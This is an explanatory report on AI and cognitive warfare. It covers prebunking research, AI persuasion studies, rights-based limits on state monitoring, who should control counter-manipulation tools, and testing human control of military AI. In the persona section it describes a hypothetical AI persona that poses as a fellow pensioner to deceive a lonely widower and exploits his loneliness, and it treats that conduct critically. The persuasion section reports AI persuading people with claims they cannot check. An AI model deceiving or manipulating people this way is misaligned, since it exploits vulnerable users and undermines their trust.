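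Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter, aimed at 967,640 users. Some were meant to see a prebunking video and others an unrelated one. In the pilot, about 0.47% of the tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both groups, and the larger study found no meaningful change either. But only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw a video, so the result is weak evidence about whether the videos work. The researchers also obtained opposite, statistically significant effects by changing the number of hours they analysed, so a defence ministry that wants to show quick success could be misled by such results.

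Estimates conflict on how long prebunking lasts. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which the effect of their video faded within 48 hours. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites effects that last at least a week, and three months or more with reminders. The statement also relies on a meta-analysis about which Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raise serious concerns in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

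Forecasts of the effect on sharing are therefore uncertain. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what prebunking would do on Twitter, but relies on three assumptions that the field studies can't confirm: that the effect carries over from YouTube, that it lasts a month, and that sharing falls in proportion to belief.

A common worry is that warnings about manipulation make people distrust everything. In July 2026, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* compared five conditions, from no briefing to a full explanation of misinformation strategies. The researchers measured how much more believable people found true claims than false ones. Someone who only became more cynical would find both less believable, so their score would not improve. According to the title, the playbook improved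 people's judgement without making them more cynical.

Labels and fact-checks come after a false story has begun to spread. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews research in which both reduced belief in false stories, but often only modestly. People often keep drawing conclusions from a story after seeing it corrected. The paper also finds that conversations with an AI can reduce false beliefs but don't teach people to spot the next falsehood on their own, so a defender who relied on these conversations would have to keep providing them.

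Van Diggelen and colleagues give no measurement of how well dampening the spread of posts works. The case for it rests mainly on arithmetic. A message can't persuade people who never see it, and if readers respond alike, halving a rumour's audience removes as much persuasion as halving its effect on each reader. Researchers need to measure whether a platform can reduce the audience in time, and without also hiding the corrections.

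### How persuasive AI has become

Van Diggelen and colleagues feared an AI that would learn to out-argue people and be available to anyone. The best evidence so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses.

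The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote: 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

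The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. These findings weaken the case for a defence that depends on readers noticing lies. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

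But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes, longer than most people would give a stranger on social media. A manipulator would have to reach people often, which gives the defender more chances to notice.

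The fear of messages tailored to each person has less support. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises conflicting studies. Tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles helped considerably in one study, but in a larger set of experiments it added little and factual detail mattered more.

A designer could apply the finding about quantity by having a platform limit how long and how fast automated accounts may reply, without judging what they say. This "shape" measure would pose little danger to free speech, but the platform would have to identify automated accounts. An attacker could also run more of them, and the experiment limited only each conversation, not the number of conversations.

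The defender could also use persuasive AI to counter rumours. Van Diggelen and colleagues require the defender to be completely open about its identity and intent, because hidden intent is part of what makes the attacker's messages manipulative. Openness alone is not enough, given the Hackenburg results. AI in that study made roughly 37 claims per conversation on average. If five of those claims were wrong, even an openly official chatbot could mislead people without anyone noticing. Somebody would have to check the claims before the chatbot used them.

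### The operators as targets

The people who run a counter-manipulation system read hostile material all day. Knowing that it may be false doesn't fully protect them, since false stories can influence people even after a correction. An attacker who understands the review process can also target it directly. If the attacker flooded the queue with 5,000 decoys, reviewing them at two minutes each would take 167 hours. False complaints could also turn the reviewers against an innocent critic of the attacker.

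*Bias Vs. Bots* proposes a course, based on the Austrian Armed Forces' decision-making process, to prepare officers to resist manipulation. Officers first learn about cognitive biases and study real cases, such as Ukraine's publicity for an offensive near Kherson in 2022, which drew Russian forces away from Kharkiv. They then practise "cognitive checkpoints", fixed moments in planning when they must name their assumptions, consider other interpretations and ask whether emotion is affecting their judgement. In a staff exercise, one participant watches for group pressure and discusses it with the others afterwards.

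One checkpoint question is who benefits from a piece of information. The course warns that the answer can mislead, as the Sydney rumour shows. The rumour suited pro-Kremlin accounts, antisemites and people who wanted to draw attention away from their own false accusations against Muslims, but most of them could benefit without having started it. Officers therefore have to list several possible beneficiaries, separate those who may have started a story from those who only exploited it, and look for evidence against their preferred explanation.

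The course ends in an exercise called Operation Broken Signal. Officers receive a mission, such as a humanitarian evacuation, along with simulated news and social media. For 45 to 60 minutes they face manipulated maps and fake posts attributed to decision-makers, mixed with accurate reports. They then have half an hour to decide what to do. The debriefing is the longest part, at 60 to 90 minutes, and covers how they reached the decision.

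The course is only a proposal, and no trial has shown that its graduates are better at resisting manipulation. Some of its tools may be out of date. The proposal includes practice with Botometer, which scores accounts by features such as their activity and network, but Trokhymovych and colleagues write that such methods fail against sophisticated bots that use AI.

It is also a course for commanders, and reviewers face a different temptation. With the figures used above, a reviewer who called every flagged post harmless would be right 91% of the time but would let through every hostile post the detector had found. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of reviewers' performance. Supervisors could mix posts with known answers into the queue, including some the software has mislabelled, and count each kind of mistake separately. They should also vary the political side of these posts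 to check whether reviewers judge one community's anger more harshly than another's.

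## Whether armed forces may use such tools on the public

A counter-manipulation system would raise a legal problem even if it never mislabelled a post, because a government would be using it to watch its own citizens' conversations and sometimes to steer them. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from within ELSA Lab Defence, whose grant supported a study by Lahmann, Custers and Scott, legal scholars at Leiden University. Their paper, *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (2025), examines a range of proposals, including the lab's own early warning system and the system that van Diggelen and colleagues outlined.

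### The Leiden argument

Tools against cognitive warfare can be seen as a form of epistemic paternalism, in which the state interferes with what people read, without asking them, to improve what they believe. Social media companies do this too when they remove posts, but their users have agreed to a contract. Citizens have no such contract with the armed forces, so the state needs a legal basis for using these tools.

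The interference also begins long before a post disappears.

| What the tool does | Rights it affects most directly | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from a large collection of posts | Privacy and data protection | It needs data on ordinary people to tell them apart from hostile actors |
| Monitors and flags posts | Privacy, freedom of expression | A flag encourages officials to act against the post |
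| Labels posts, slows their spread or publishes replies | Freedom of expression and of information | The state is sorting good information from bad |
| Removes posts or bans accounts | The same, plus freedom of the media if the account belongs to a news outlet | Some people can no longer speak, and others can no longer read them |

Asking people for consent to use their posts would not solve the privacy problem, because those who refused would leave gaps in the data and make the detector less reliable.

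Lahmann and colleagues add the collective right to self-determination. Lawyers usually invoke it against foreign interference, but it also protects a people's democratic choices from their own government. A government that filters political debate influences the process through which voters are supposed to control it. People may also stop saying anything they aren't sure of, which would stifle some of the arguments that expose mistakes.

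Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary in a democratic society and serves one of the listed aims, which include national security, public health and the reputation of others. The European Court of Human Rights requires the state to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. Showing that a statement is false, or appealing vaguely to "public harm", is not enough.

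According to Lahmann and colleagues, governments will struggle to show this for cognitive warfare. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a faked recording appeared in which a pro-EU candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. His pro-Russian rival won, and many reports called the recording decisive, although Russian influence efforts in Slovakia were long established and only 18% of voters trusted their government. In Romania, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after intelligence revealed a campaign for a pro-Russian candidate, who had also benefited from anger at parties that voters saw as corrupt. Many false stories also start at home and foreign actors merely amplify them, so an official may find it impossible to restrict only the foreign part.

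That leaves the precautionary principle, which EU law uses when a danger is plausible but scientists cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Lahmann and colleagues think it might justify intervention if the measures have a basis in law and are strictly proportionate. They suggest a law that would allow the state to use AI against a campaign only after a competent authority had declared a public crisis. They would define a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health, a definition taken from Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act (not the weapon-review article of the same number). At other times, the state would have to rely on the platforms' own legal duties to manage risks.

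### Where the argument is weaker

The doubts about causation apply mainly to elections and public opinion. The Sydney rumour clearly harmed the student it named, and protecting a person's reputation is one of the aims that Article 10 lists. A narrow measure against posts that falsely accuse a private person of murder would therefore be much easier to justify than a measure against "division". But it would have little to do with defence, since it would apply equally whether a Russian agent or a careless member of the public wrote the post.

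In newer experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed opinions considerably, but much of the change later faded. This supports scepticism about lasting effects, though a recording released two days before a vote could influence the result even if its effect soon fades.

The precautionary principle is an awkward basis for restricting speech without proof of harm. Regulators use it for chemicals, but a manufacturer forced to withdraw a chemical can still criticise the decision in public, which a censored speaker may be unable to do. Censorship also has serious and uncertain harms, so a government could cite the principle either for acting or for holding back. The legal scholar Martin Husovec, whose objection Lahmann and colleagues report, fears that applying the principle would give regulators broad political powers over speech that belong with parliament.

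The crisis condition is also hard to apply to monitoring. Somebody has to notice a campaign before an authority can declare a crisis, but continuous monitoring itself interferes with rights. If monitoring is allowed only in a crisis, the warning may come too late, while allowing it at all times would let the most widespread intrusion continue in normal times. One option is to watch known foreign networks continuously and monitor more widely only in a declared crisis, although this would miss new networks.

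### Which law applies in peacetime

Armed forces plan operations under humanitarian law, but that law applies only in armed conflict or occupation. Most cognitive warfare falls below that threshold, and calling it "warfare" does not give a government wartime powers. Even in an armed conflict, the rules of distinction and proportionality cover attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence. Most propaganda is not an attack in this sense. The protocol expressly permits misinformation as a ruse against an enemy, but prohibits threats of violence meant mainly to terrorise civilians. In peacetime, constitutions, human rights treaties and data protection law are the main limits on how a government treats its own citizens.

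Freedom of thought is protected more strictly than freedom of expression. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict what people express, for listed reasons, but allows no interference with the opinions they hold. Lawyers have not settled when influence becomes interference. A public information campaign under the government's own name is almost certainly acceptable, but secretly using somebody's anxieties to change their political opinion is much harder to defend, even if the new opinion is better founded.

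The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis for processing personal data, keep the data adequately secure and record what they do with it. They must also carry out an impact assessment for high-risk processing. People can ask to see, correct or erase their data. Member states may restrict those rights to safeguard defence and national security, and the regulation does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law. Citizens may therefore be least able to check data used for defence and national security, where errors have the most serious consequences.

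The EU AI Act leaves a larger gap. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation uses them. The exclusion can therefore cover a civilian intelligence service's systems as well as an army's.

The Act doesn't apply to an army that uses a detector solely to find foreign campaigns aimed at its troops abroad. If an interior ministry then uses the same software to protect public order at home, the Act applies and the ministry must make sure the system complies. The heaviest duties cover only certain listed uses, one of which is influencing how people vote. That might include an AI that answers false claims before a referendum, although the agency using it could reply that it intends only to correct facts.

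Some campaigns threaten both national security and public order, and an agency that wants to use the tool has a reason to cite national security, because that purpose carries fewer duties. A defence ministry could close this gap by voluntarily applying the Act's civilian standards whenever a system processes posts by the country's own population. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies despite the exclusion, so a citizen who learns of an interference with their rights can challenge it in court.

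### The duty to defend the public

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2023), in *Cognitive warfare*, takes the threat more seriously than the Leiden lawyers do, but accepts similar limits. (He is not the Tim Miller who proposed evaluative AI.) Lahmann and colleagues report that he sees cognitive warfare as targeting whole populations, typically to harm individuals psychologically and sometimes physically, and to harm institutions by undermining their processes and purposes. The abuse of the Sydney student is an example of harm to an individual, while a false message that polling stations have closed would harm an institution even if it distressed nobody who read it.

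Miller discusses defensive and offensive measures against such campaigns and looks for those that comply with moral principles. His main concepts include necessity and proportionality, and he holds that a state must not violate its citizens' rights when it takes such measures. A measure can be proportionate without being necessary. Blocking every post about the polling stations for an hour might be proportionate if thousands of people would otherwise lose their vote, but it would be unnecessary if a notice from the electoral commission at the top of each feed worked equally well.

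Supporters of intervention can make a stronger case than they usually do. A citizen can doubt a single post but cannot see that 400 accounts belong to the same foreign office. The state may have that information, and it asks citizens to rely on it for defence against foreign powers. If officials know about an operation and let it run, they are failing the people who depend on them. According to an article on cognitive warfare in NATO's military journal The Three Swords (2025), most people don't know what openings they give adversaries to influence them, and a purely military view of the problem is insufficient.

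A duty to act has some legal support. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), three former members of parliament complained that the government had not properly investigated Russian interference in elections. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation and left states wide discretion over how to respond, but said they should not remain passive when they have evidence of a threat to their democratic processes.

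A government could meet this duty by publishing its evidence about the 400 accounts, which would restrict nobody's speech. *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, a dissertation at York University in Canada, likewise argues against relying on reactive efforts to filter and remove hostile material. Lahmann and colleagues would instead leave the response to platforms in ordinary times, but this assumes that platforms will do their part. After the Sydney stabbings, Elon Musk at first refused an order from Australia's online safety regulator for X to remove graphic footage. If a company ignores its duties, the government needs another remedy, such as a fine or a court order, neither of which requires an army to monitor the public.

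### Who should control the tool

Van Diggelen and colleagues write that whoever controls a counter-manipulation system has power over social media users, who must accept the controllers and not see them as oppressors. They suggest giving control to a government institution that transparently represents an elected government, users who help shape the AI's behaviour, leaders of online communities, or a mixture of these. The table adds the armed forces and the platforms to these candidates, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

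| In control | Competence | Independence | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Strong on foreign operations, weak on domestic politics | Weak, because they take orders from the government | Probably low for monitoring at home |
| Civilian agency | Good, if it receives intelligence and can hire analysts | Depends on who appoints its head and sets its budget | Better if it publishes its evidence |
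| Platforms | The best data on accounts, but only on their own service | Partial, because owners have commercial and political interests | Users accepted the terms, often without reading them |
| Parliament | Too slow for single posts, well placed to set limits | Includes the opposition, but the majority may protect its government | Strong formal legitimacy |
| User communities | Understand local jokes and slang, but can't see hidden networks | Free of the state, but attackers can infiltrate them | High among members, uncertain among others |

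In 2020 the Dutch army's new Land Information Manoeuvre Centre monitored social media in the Netherlands to track the coronavirus pandemic, including disinformation about it. The newspaper *NRC* revealed the work that November. The defence minister stopped it within weeks because its legal basis was inadequate, which was reason enough even if the analysts were competent and censored nothing.

A civilian agency avoids some of these objections. In 2021 France set up VIGINUM, which detects foreign digital interference, under the secretariat that advises the prime minister on defence and security. Sweden opened its Psychological Defence Agency in 2022. But a civilian agency may still lack independence. If it represents the elected government, as van Diggelen and colleagues propose, it may have to judge rumours about its own minister during an election in which the governing party is competing.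 A fixed term for its director and a seat for the opposition on its supervisory board would help more than moving the work from the military to a civilian agency.

Even proposals for NATO to go on the offensive tend to treat the domestic public separately. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) proposes "persistent narrative offense" but divides it between a shield for the domestic cognitive space and an alliance sword. *Cognitive warfare as part of society*, from HCSS, the think tank in the lab's consortium, proposes that each nation deal with the problem in its own society under a transparent framework that balances active defence with free speech.

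No single candidate does well on all three criteria, so dividing the work makes sense. The armed forces could pass on what they learn about foreign operators without collecting citizens' posts. A civilian agency could investigate and publish its findings, while platforms apply their own rules to the accounts it identifies. Parliament would authorise the arrangement and later renew or end it, and user communities could help check whether the detector misclassifies their language.

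The weak point is the agency's contact with the platforms. If an official sends a company a list of posts and the company deletes them to stay on good terms with the government, the state has in effect restricted speech without following any of the rules that bind it. Every such request should therefore be in writing, cite a legal ground and go into a register that the supervisory board can read.

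### AI personas for vulnerable people

In January 2026 the NATO Defense College published *War is a mind game*, a paper by Havlik and Horáček of the Czech National Institute of Mental Health. They argue that NATO's current countermeasures, such as prebunking and building trust, don't fully address the deeper psychological vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.

According to press reports, the paper contains a proposal for AI personas that would talk to vulnerable groups. The College's published summary contains no such proposal, and the details come from TASS, the Russian state news agency, which has an obvious interest in how NATO looks. On 27 January, TASS reported that the alliance planned to introduce the technology. Two days later, in *Колледж НАТО предложил создать цифровых ИИ-персон для защиты от фейков*, TASS (2026) described it only as something NATO "could explore", quoting the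 paper. According to that article, the personas would give people reliable information, reduce their uncertainty and run exercises to inoculate them against disinformation. They would adapt how they communicate to each person's cognitive traits and vulnerabilities. If the quotations are accurate, the idea is a suggestion by two academics, and there is no sign that NATO has adopted it.

The idea is still a good test for the principles above, and for the openness about identity and intent that van Diggelen and colleagues demand of a defender, because it combines a kind purpose with a method that an attacker might use. Imagine a widower of 70 who lives alone and has begun to share posts claiming that the army is hiding its casualties. A persona could approach him in several ways:

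- It poses as Marie, a fellow pensioner with the same worries.
- It says that it is an AI run by the defence ministry and offers to answer questions about casualties.
- It says the same, and adds that software selected him because lonely people who share such posts are easy to manipulate.

The first message conceals who is speaking. Michael Skerker (2023), an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, argues that it is presumptively immoral and illegitimate for liberal states to send deceptive or manipulative messages to "non-liable audiences", roughly people who have done nothing to forfeit their protection. The widower is clearly one of them, so the ministry can't excuse Marie because everything she tells him is true.

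The second message is open about identity but not fully about intent, since he doesn't learn why he received it. Only the third is completely open, and he would probably find it insulting and block the sender. He would also learn that the ministry had been profiling him, which would confirm his existing distrust of the army. Lahmann's earlier essay *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) describes a similar backfire. In his example, a citizen who opposes the government receives an automatic official phone alert that a story about vaccine dangers is false and part of a Russian campaign.

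It is also hard to decide when a tool may adapt to a person's weaknesses. Using short sentences for someone who reads slowly is considerate, but using his loneliness to keep him talking is exploitation, even if it is for his own good. A designer could distinguish the two by asking whether the technique would still work after the person was told exactly what it was, as short sentences would and feigned friendship would not.

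The AI Act would restrict some of this if a civilian body ran the persona for a civilian purpose. The Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also prohibits exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation in ways that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues object that the Act's ban on manipulation covers hidden content but not a sender's hidden intent. The ban also mentions purposefully deceptive techniques, however, so it may reach further than they think. But none of these rules would apply if a defence ministry ran the same persona solely for defence.

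A persona can be open about its identity and intent, but probably only by giving up most of what makes it a persona. A labelled chatbot would meet the demand for openness if anyone could choose to use it, it gave everyone the same facts and it kept no secret profiles. But the people most at risk may never use it. A ministry could try to reach them through doctors, libraries or relatives, who can judge better than a detector whether a lonely man wants to talk about the army.

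### Safeguards for users

A design that allows intervention needs safeguards for people it wrongly affects. The table gives possible requirements for a civilian agency that asks platforms to restrict posts, with illustrative time limits.

| Safeguard | Possible requirement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The author learns which post is affected, what happened to it, under which rule and how to object | It may help an attacker |
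| Appeal | A body outside the agency decides within 24 hours, or the restriction lapses | Some evidence may be secret |
| Human review | People confirm each restriction and record their reasons | Reviewers may simply follow the software |
| Audit | Outside experts check a random sample of decisions every three months | They need access to classified material |
| Time limits | Each restriction lasts at most seven days and each monitoring order at most 30, unless a judge renews it | Renewal can become routine |

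Telling users that their posts have been removed or demoted gives professional attackers little help, because they can check from a second account whether a post is still visible. Silence mainly keeps innocent users from finding out. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove or demote posts, and a state system should do at least as much. The notice can name the rule and say that software flagged the post, but leave out the features that the detector uses. If notice would ruin an investigation, a judge could allow a delay with a fixed end date. Monitoring affects too many people for individual notices, but the agency can publish which platforms it watches, what data it collects and how long it keeps them.

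An appeal that takes three weeks is almost useless for political speech, because the post returns after people have stopped discussing the issue. Making the restriction lapse automatically addresses this delay and gives the agency an incentive to staff the appeals body properly. If the case rests on classified evidence, the post's author can't answer it directly. A lawyer with a security clearance could see the evidence and argue on the author's behalf, but may be unable to ask the author a question whose answer would explain it.

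The second reviewer proposed above for removals and bans should not see the first reviewer's decision. People also need to review the initial conclusion that a set of posts forms a foreign campaign. If that conclusion is wrong, even careful reviewers may restrict hundreds of posts by an ordinary protest movement.

Appeals are a poor measure of how often the system errs. If it wrongly restricts 500 authors and one in 20 appeals, the agency hears from only 25, who are likely to be the more confident ones. Auditors should therefore sample decisions that nobody contested and compare mistakes across languages and political communities. They should also check the register of requests to platforms, since an agency can report few restrictions of its own while companies delete posts at its suggestion.

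Time limits on emergency powers also have to cover the data collected under them. When a crisis ends, an agency that gained access to private groups should delete what it collected, unless a court needs the material as evidence. But deleting the posts doesn't change a detector already trained on them, so the law would have to specify whether the agency must also retire the detector or retrain it without those posts. Otherwise, the agency could go on using it to sort citizens' posts in normal times.

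## Testing the team and reviewing it through its life

Before an agency can decide whether to retire a detector, it has to know how well the software and its reviewers work together. It can't learn this by testing the software alone, because human control also depends on the people. Van Diggelen and colleagues want designers to test such teams early and often in a laboratory, where a moral mistake harms nobody. They propose measuring whether people feel in control, whether they can make the moral decisions, and whether they think afterwards that the team behaved rightly.

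### Three measures of human control

Researchers can measure experienced control with questionnaires and interviews, for example by asking operators how far they agree that they could have stopped the machine at any time. The answers may help predict whether people will use a system willingly, but a person can feel in control without being so. A guard who has gone months without needing a stop button may rate it highly, even if it works half a second too late to prevent a shot. People can also feel less in control than they are. Soldiers in the TNO robot study felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, although it might have been following their instructions exactly.

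Researchers can check the questionnaire by disconnecting the stop button in half of the simulated runs and telling participants only later. If people report equal control in both halves, the scores reflect how confident they felt rather than how much control they had.

Moral ability means having enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well and to understand what is morally at stake. Testers can examine expertise beforehand by asking about the law and the machine's known faults. They commonly measure awareness by freezing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking who is nearby and what the machine is about to do. Van Diggelen and colleagues look at how accurately planners, who exercise prior control, can predict the moral circumstances. A tester could ask planners to list the people they expect a robot to meet, then compare the list with what happens.

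An average reaction time can hide how often a guard reacts too late. Suppose a guard has six seconds to react to a car and needs five on average. If the reaction times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two seconds, the guard will be too slow in about 31% of cases. Participants in a laboratory also expect something to go wrong. A guard who faces an attack every ten minutes in a simulator stays alert, but a real guard may wave through thousands of harmless cars before an attack, so the tests need some long, uneventful runs.

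Moral ability may also decline after the test. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can become worse at doing it themselves. Testers should therefore repeat the measurement after some months of use, with the machine switched off in some runs.

For the remaining measure, researchers ask team members in hindsight whether their decisions were ethically appropriate. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest this because researchers can't look up a person's values the way they can a written guideline. But people tend to defend what they have done, and they judge a reckless decision more kindly if it turned out well. Testers can reduce the second problem by stopping the recording before the outcome. They can also show it to people outside the team, such as former aid workers, because those who fired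 the weapon are poor judges of the danger to bystanders.

This kind of judgement matters more for planning software than for a classifier. A tester can in principle find out whether a vehicle really was a tank, but has no correct answer to check a plan against. As the U.S. Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* puts it, "Faster is easy to measure; however, better is not."

Averaging the three scores would be a mistake, because an operator who knows they have lost control may call for help, while one with equally little control but more confidence probably won't. There is also no agreed pass mark. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025) notes that a US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the blueprint from the REAIM summits refers to "appropriate levels of human control". A tester still has to ask somebody what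 "appropriate" means for the weapon being tested.

### The feedback loop and the guns at the gate

People, machines and enemies all change after a laboratory test. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes reviewing the whole team for as long as the system exists. The method, called SOTEF, has four connected loops, ordered from slowest to fastest. The paper doesn't give exact periods, so the timescales in the table are rough guesses.

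| Loop | Timescale | Typical participants | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Years | Legislators, policymakers, lawyers | Laws, principles and limits of use for all the other loops |
| Design | Months to years | Soldiers, ethicists, engineers, people affected | Requirements for developers, and new applications for lawmakers to consider |
| Development | Weeks to months | Engineers, manufacturers, trainers | A tested system and trained users, and reports of requirements that can't be met |
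| Operation | Seconds to months | Commanders, operators | Incidents, reviews and decisions not to use the system |

Heijnen and colleagues criticise current governance, in which committees often meet once and consider experience with particular systems only when events force them to. During development, they do not want engineers to decide how a moral value should affect the machine's behaviour. An engineer who finds that two requirements conflict should send the problem back to the designers, so the design has to include a way to do this.

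They illustrate the method with an urban military base. For months, attackers have driven cars full of explosives at its gate. The cars look like ordinary traffic until the drivers accelerate, which leaves the guards very little time to respond. The base commander has installed RivalReveal, a fictional set of remotely activated, rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. The guns may hit bystanders or base staff in the target zone, and a guard may misidentify a car.

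Lawyers first review the weapon under existing rules. Their findings lead to requirements for the guard's screen and for what the guns do when something fails. Trainers prepare the users, and the guns enter service after an evaluation. From then on, staff monitor incidents and compare them with public values. They can use what they learn to retrain guards, change the design or reconsider the ethical guidelines.

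Suppose the guns fire at a taxi whose driver accelerated to escape a fight. If the screen showed the fight and the guard missed it, retraining the guard may be enough. If the screen showed only the car's speed, the designers have to change the screen. If no screen could have helped in time, those responsible for governance must decide whether such guns should be used in a town at all. Without a clear rule for sorting incidents this way, an organisation can keep retraining guards when the fault is in the weapon.

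The scenario is also ambiguous about what the guard does. In one passage the guard commands the guns to fire at vehicles already identified as hostile, while in another the guns fire "automatically" within a zone under prior orders. Under van Diggelen and colleagues' strict rule, the first arrangement resembles the guided torpedo and the second resembles the naval mine, so a successful test of one would provide little evidence about the other.

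### Methods that fit the time available

Heijnen and colleagues sort methods of control partly by response time, the interval between an act of control and the moral behaviour it affects. They treat the categories as relative, because what counts as fast depends on the risk and the operation. The last column shows how some of their methods apply to the gate.

| Response time | Method | Use at the gate |
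|---|---|---|
| Over a day | Restrict where the system may operate | A ban on use in towns would exclude these guns altogether |
| Over a day | Select training images | Pictures of "hostile vehicles" help little when attackers drive ordinary cars |
| Over a day | Change the surroundings | Concrete barriers force every car to slow down |
| Ten seconds to a day | Plan together | Guard and software adjust the target zone before a food delivery |
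| Ten seconds to a day | Call up a prepared routine | Cameras follow any car that leaves the queue |
| Under ten seconds | Take over remotely | The guard aims the gun |
| Under ten seconds | Adapt the level of automation | Software takes over the cameras when the guard is overloaded |

A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 metres in six seconds. A guard could technically take over remotely in that time, but would easily become a moral crumple zone. Barriers that hold cars to 20 kilometres an hour would give the guard 18 seconds. In this example, the barriers would do more for human control than a better interface, and they might make the guns unnecessary. Reviewers who look only at the AI would miss that option.

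Heijnen and colleagues assume that a combination of methods works better than any single one, though they do not claim that any one method guarantees ethical behaviour. They want testers to assess the combined result. This is sensible because a barrier could improve the guard's reaction time but also create a queue of civilians inside the target zone.

### Configuration before a mission

Between development and use, somebody has to configure the system by setting its limits and goals for a particular deployment and training people for it. Heijnen and colleagues say that discussions of responsible AI often neglect this step and that methods to support it are lacking. This gap is serious because people exercise much of their prior control through configuration, and a system that has passed every review can still be dangerous with the wrong settings.

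In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found several causes, including that the battery's criteria for recognising radar-seeking missiles were too broad. They covered types from all over the world, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified much tighter settings.

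A planner configures a search robot before the mission by entering the building's layout, deciding what the robot does at closed doors and choosing the language of its recorded messages. Heijnen and colleagues point out that the moment of configuration is much harder to identify for a classifier that runs on permanently active sensors, so they want designers to define in advance what counts as configuration. The moment is also hard to identify for a detector of hostile posts. If an analyst lowers its threshold on the night of a terrorist attack, thousands more people may come under review, although nobody would describe the change as preparing a mission.

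A short procedure could work. Anyone who changes a target zone, threshold or list of search terms would record their name, the reason and when the change ends. A second person would run the new settings on stored cases before they take effect. At the gate, this could mean driving an unarmed car through a simulated version of the new zone, with a delivery truck and pedestrians in the usual places. If there is no time for that check, the guards should return to the last tested settings.

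### Human agency from the first idea to retirement

*Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze et al., 2025) extends the review to cover the time before development begins and the assessment after a system's use. It identifies twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns at different stages. At the gate, a technical concern would be whether the software mistakes a nervous driver for an attacker, and an ethical concern would be how much danger bystanders should bear. Lawyers would ask whether the weapon review covered a crowded street, and strategists might worry that fear of falling behind an opponent had shortened the tests.

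The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a later toolkit from the same research group, defines human agency as the capacities to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used. The first two largely match moral ability. The third is a useful addition to the laboratory measures, because a well-informed operator with plenty of time may still have no power to change anything. A tester could measure it by counting how many of an operator's objections changed what the machine did.

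The toolkit divides a system's life into nine stages, following a model from a research group of the IEEE Standards Association. One stage is education and training, and the last is review, reuse or retirement. The project based its recommendations on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 participants in technical, military, legal and political fields. The recommendations therefore draw on broad experience, but this is not evidence that following them reduces mistakes.

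Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, likewise consider the decisions that led up to the final one when discussing who is responsible. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) goes back as far as the choice of whether to use the system at all. An investigation of the taxi shooting should therefore also question whoever chose guns over barriers.

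### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Some research from 2025 and 2026 examines oversight of real military organisations or weapons, though less directly than a field trial would. For a thesis at Radboud University, Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven Dutch military stakeholders about a framework for human oversight of autonomous weapons. He describes its practical effectiveness as untested in military settings. Interviews can show whether officers find a framework workable, but not whether people using it would catch a mistake during an operation.

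*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (2026) comes closer to an outside audit. It compares systems attributed to Israel and Iran on technical capability, effectiveness in use, human control and legal compliance. But it relies on public reports, leaves out capabilities without public evidence, and cannot settle disputed casualty figures. Public reports may show that a person approved each target, but they rarely show how long that person took or what they saw.

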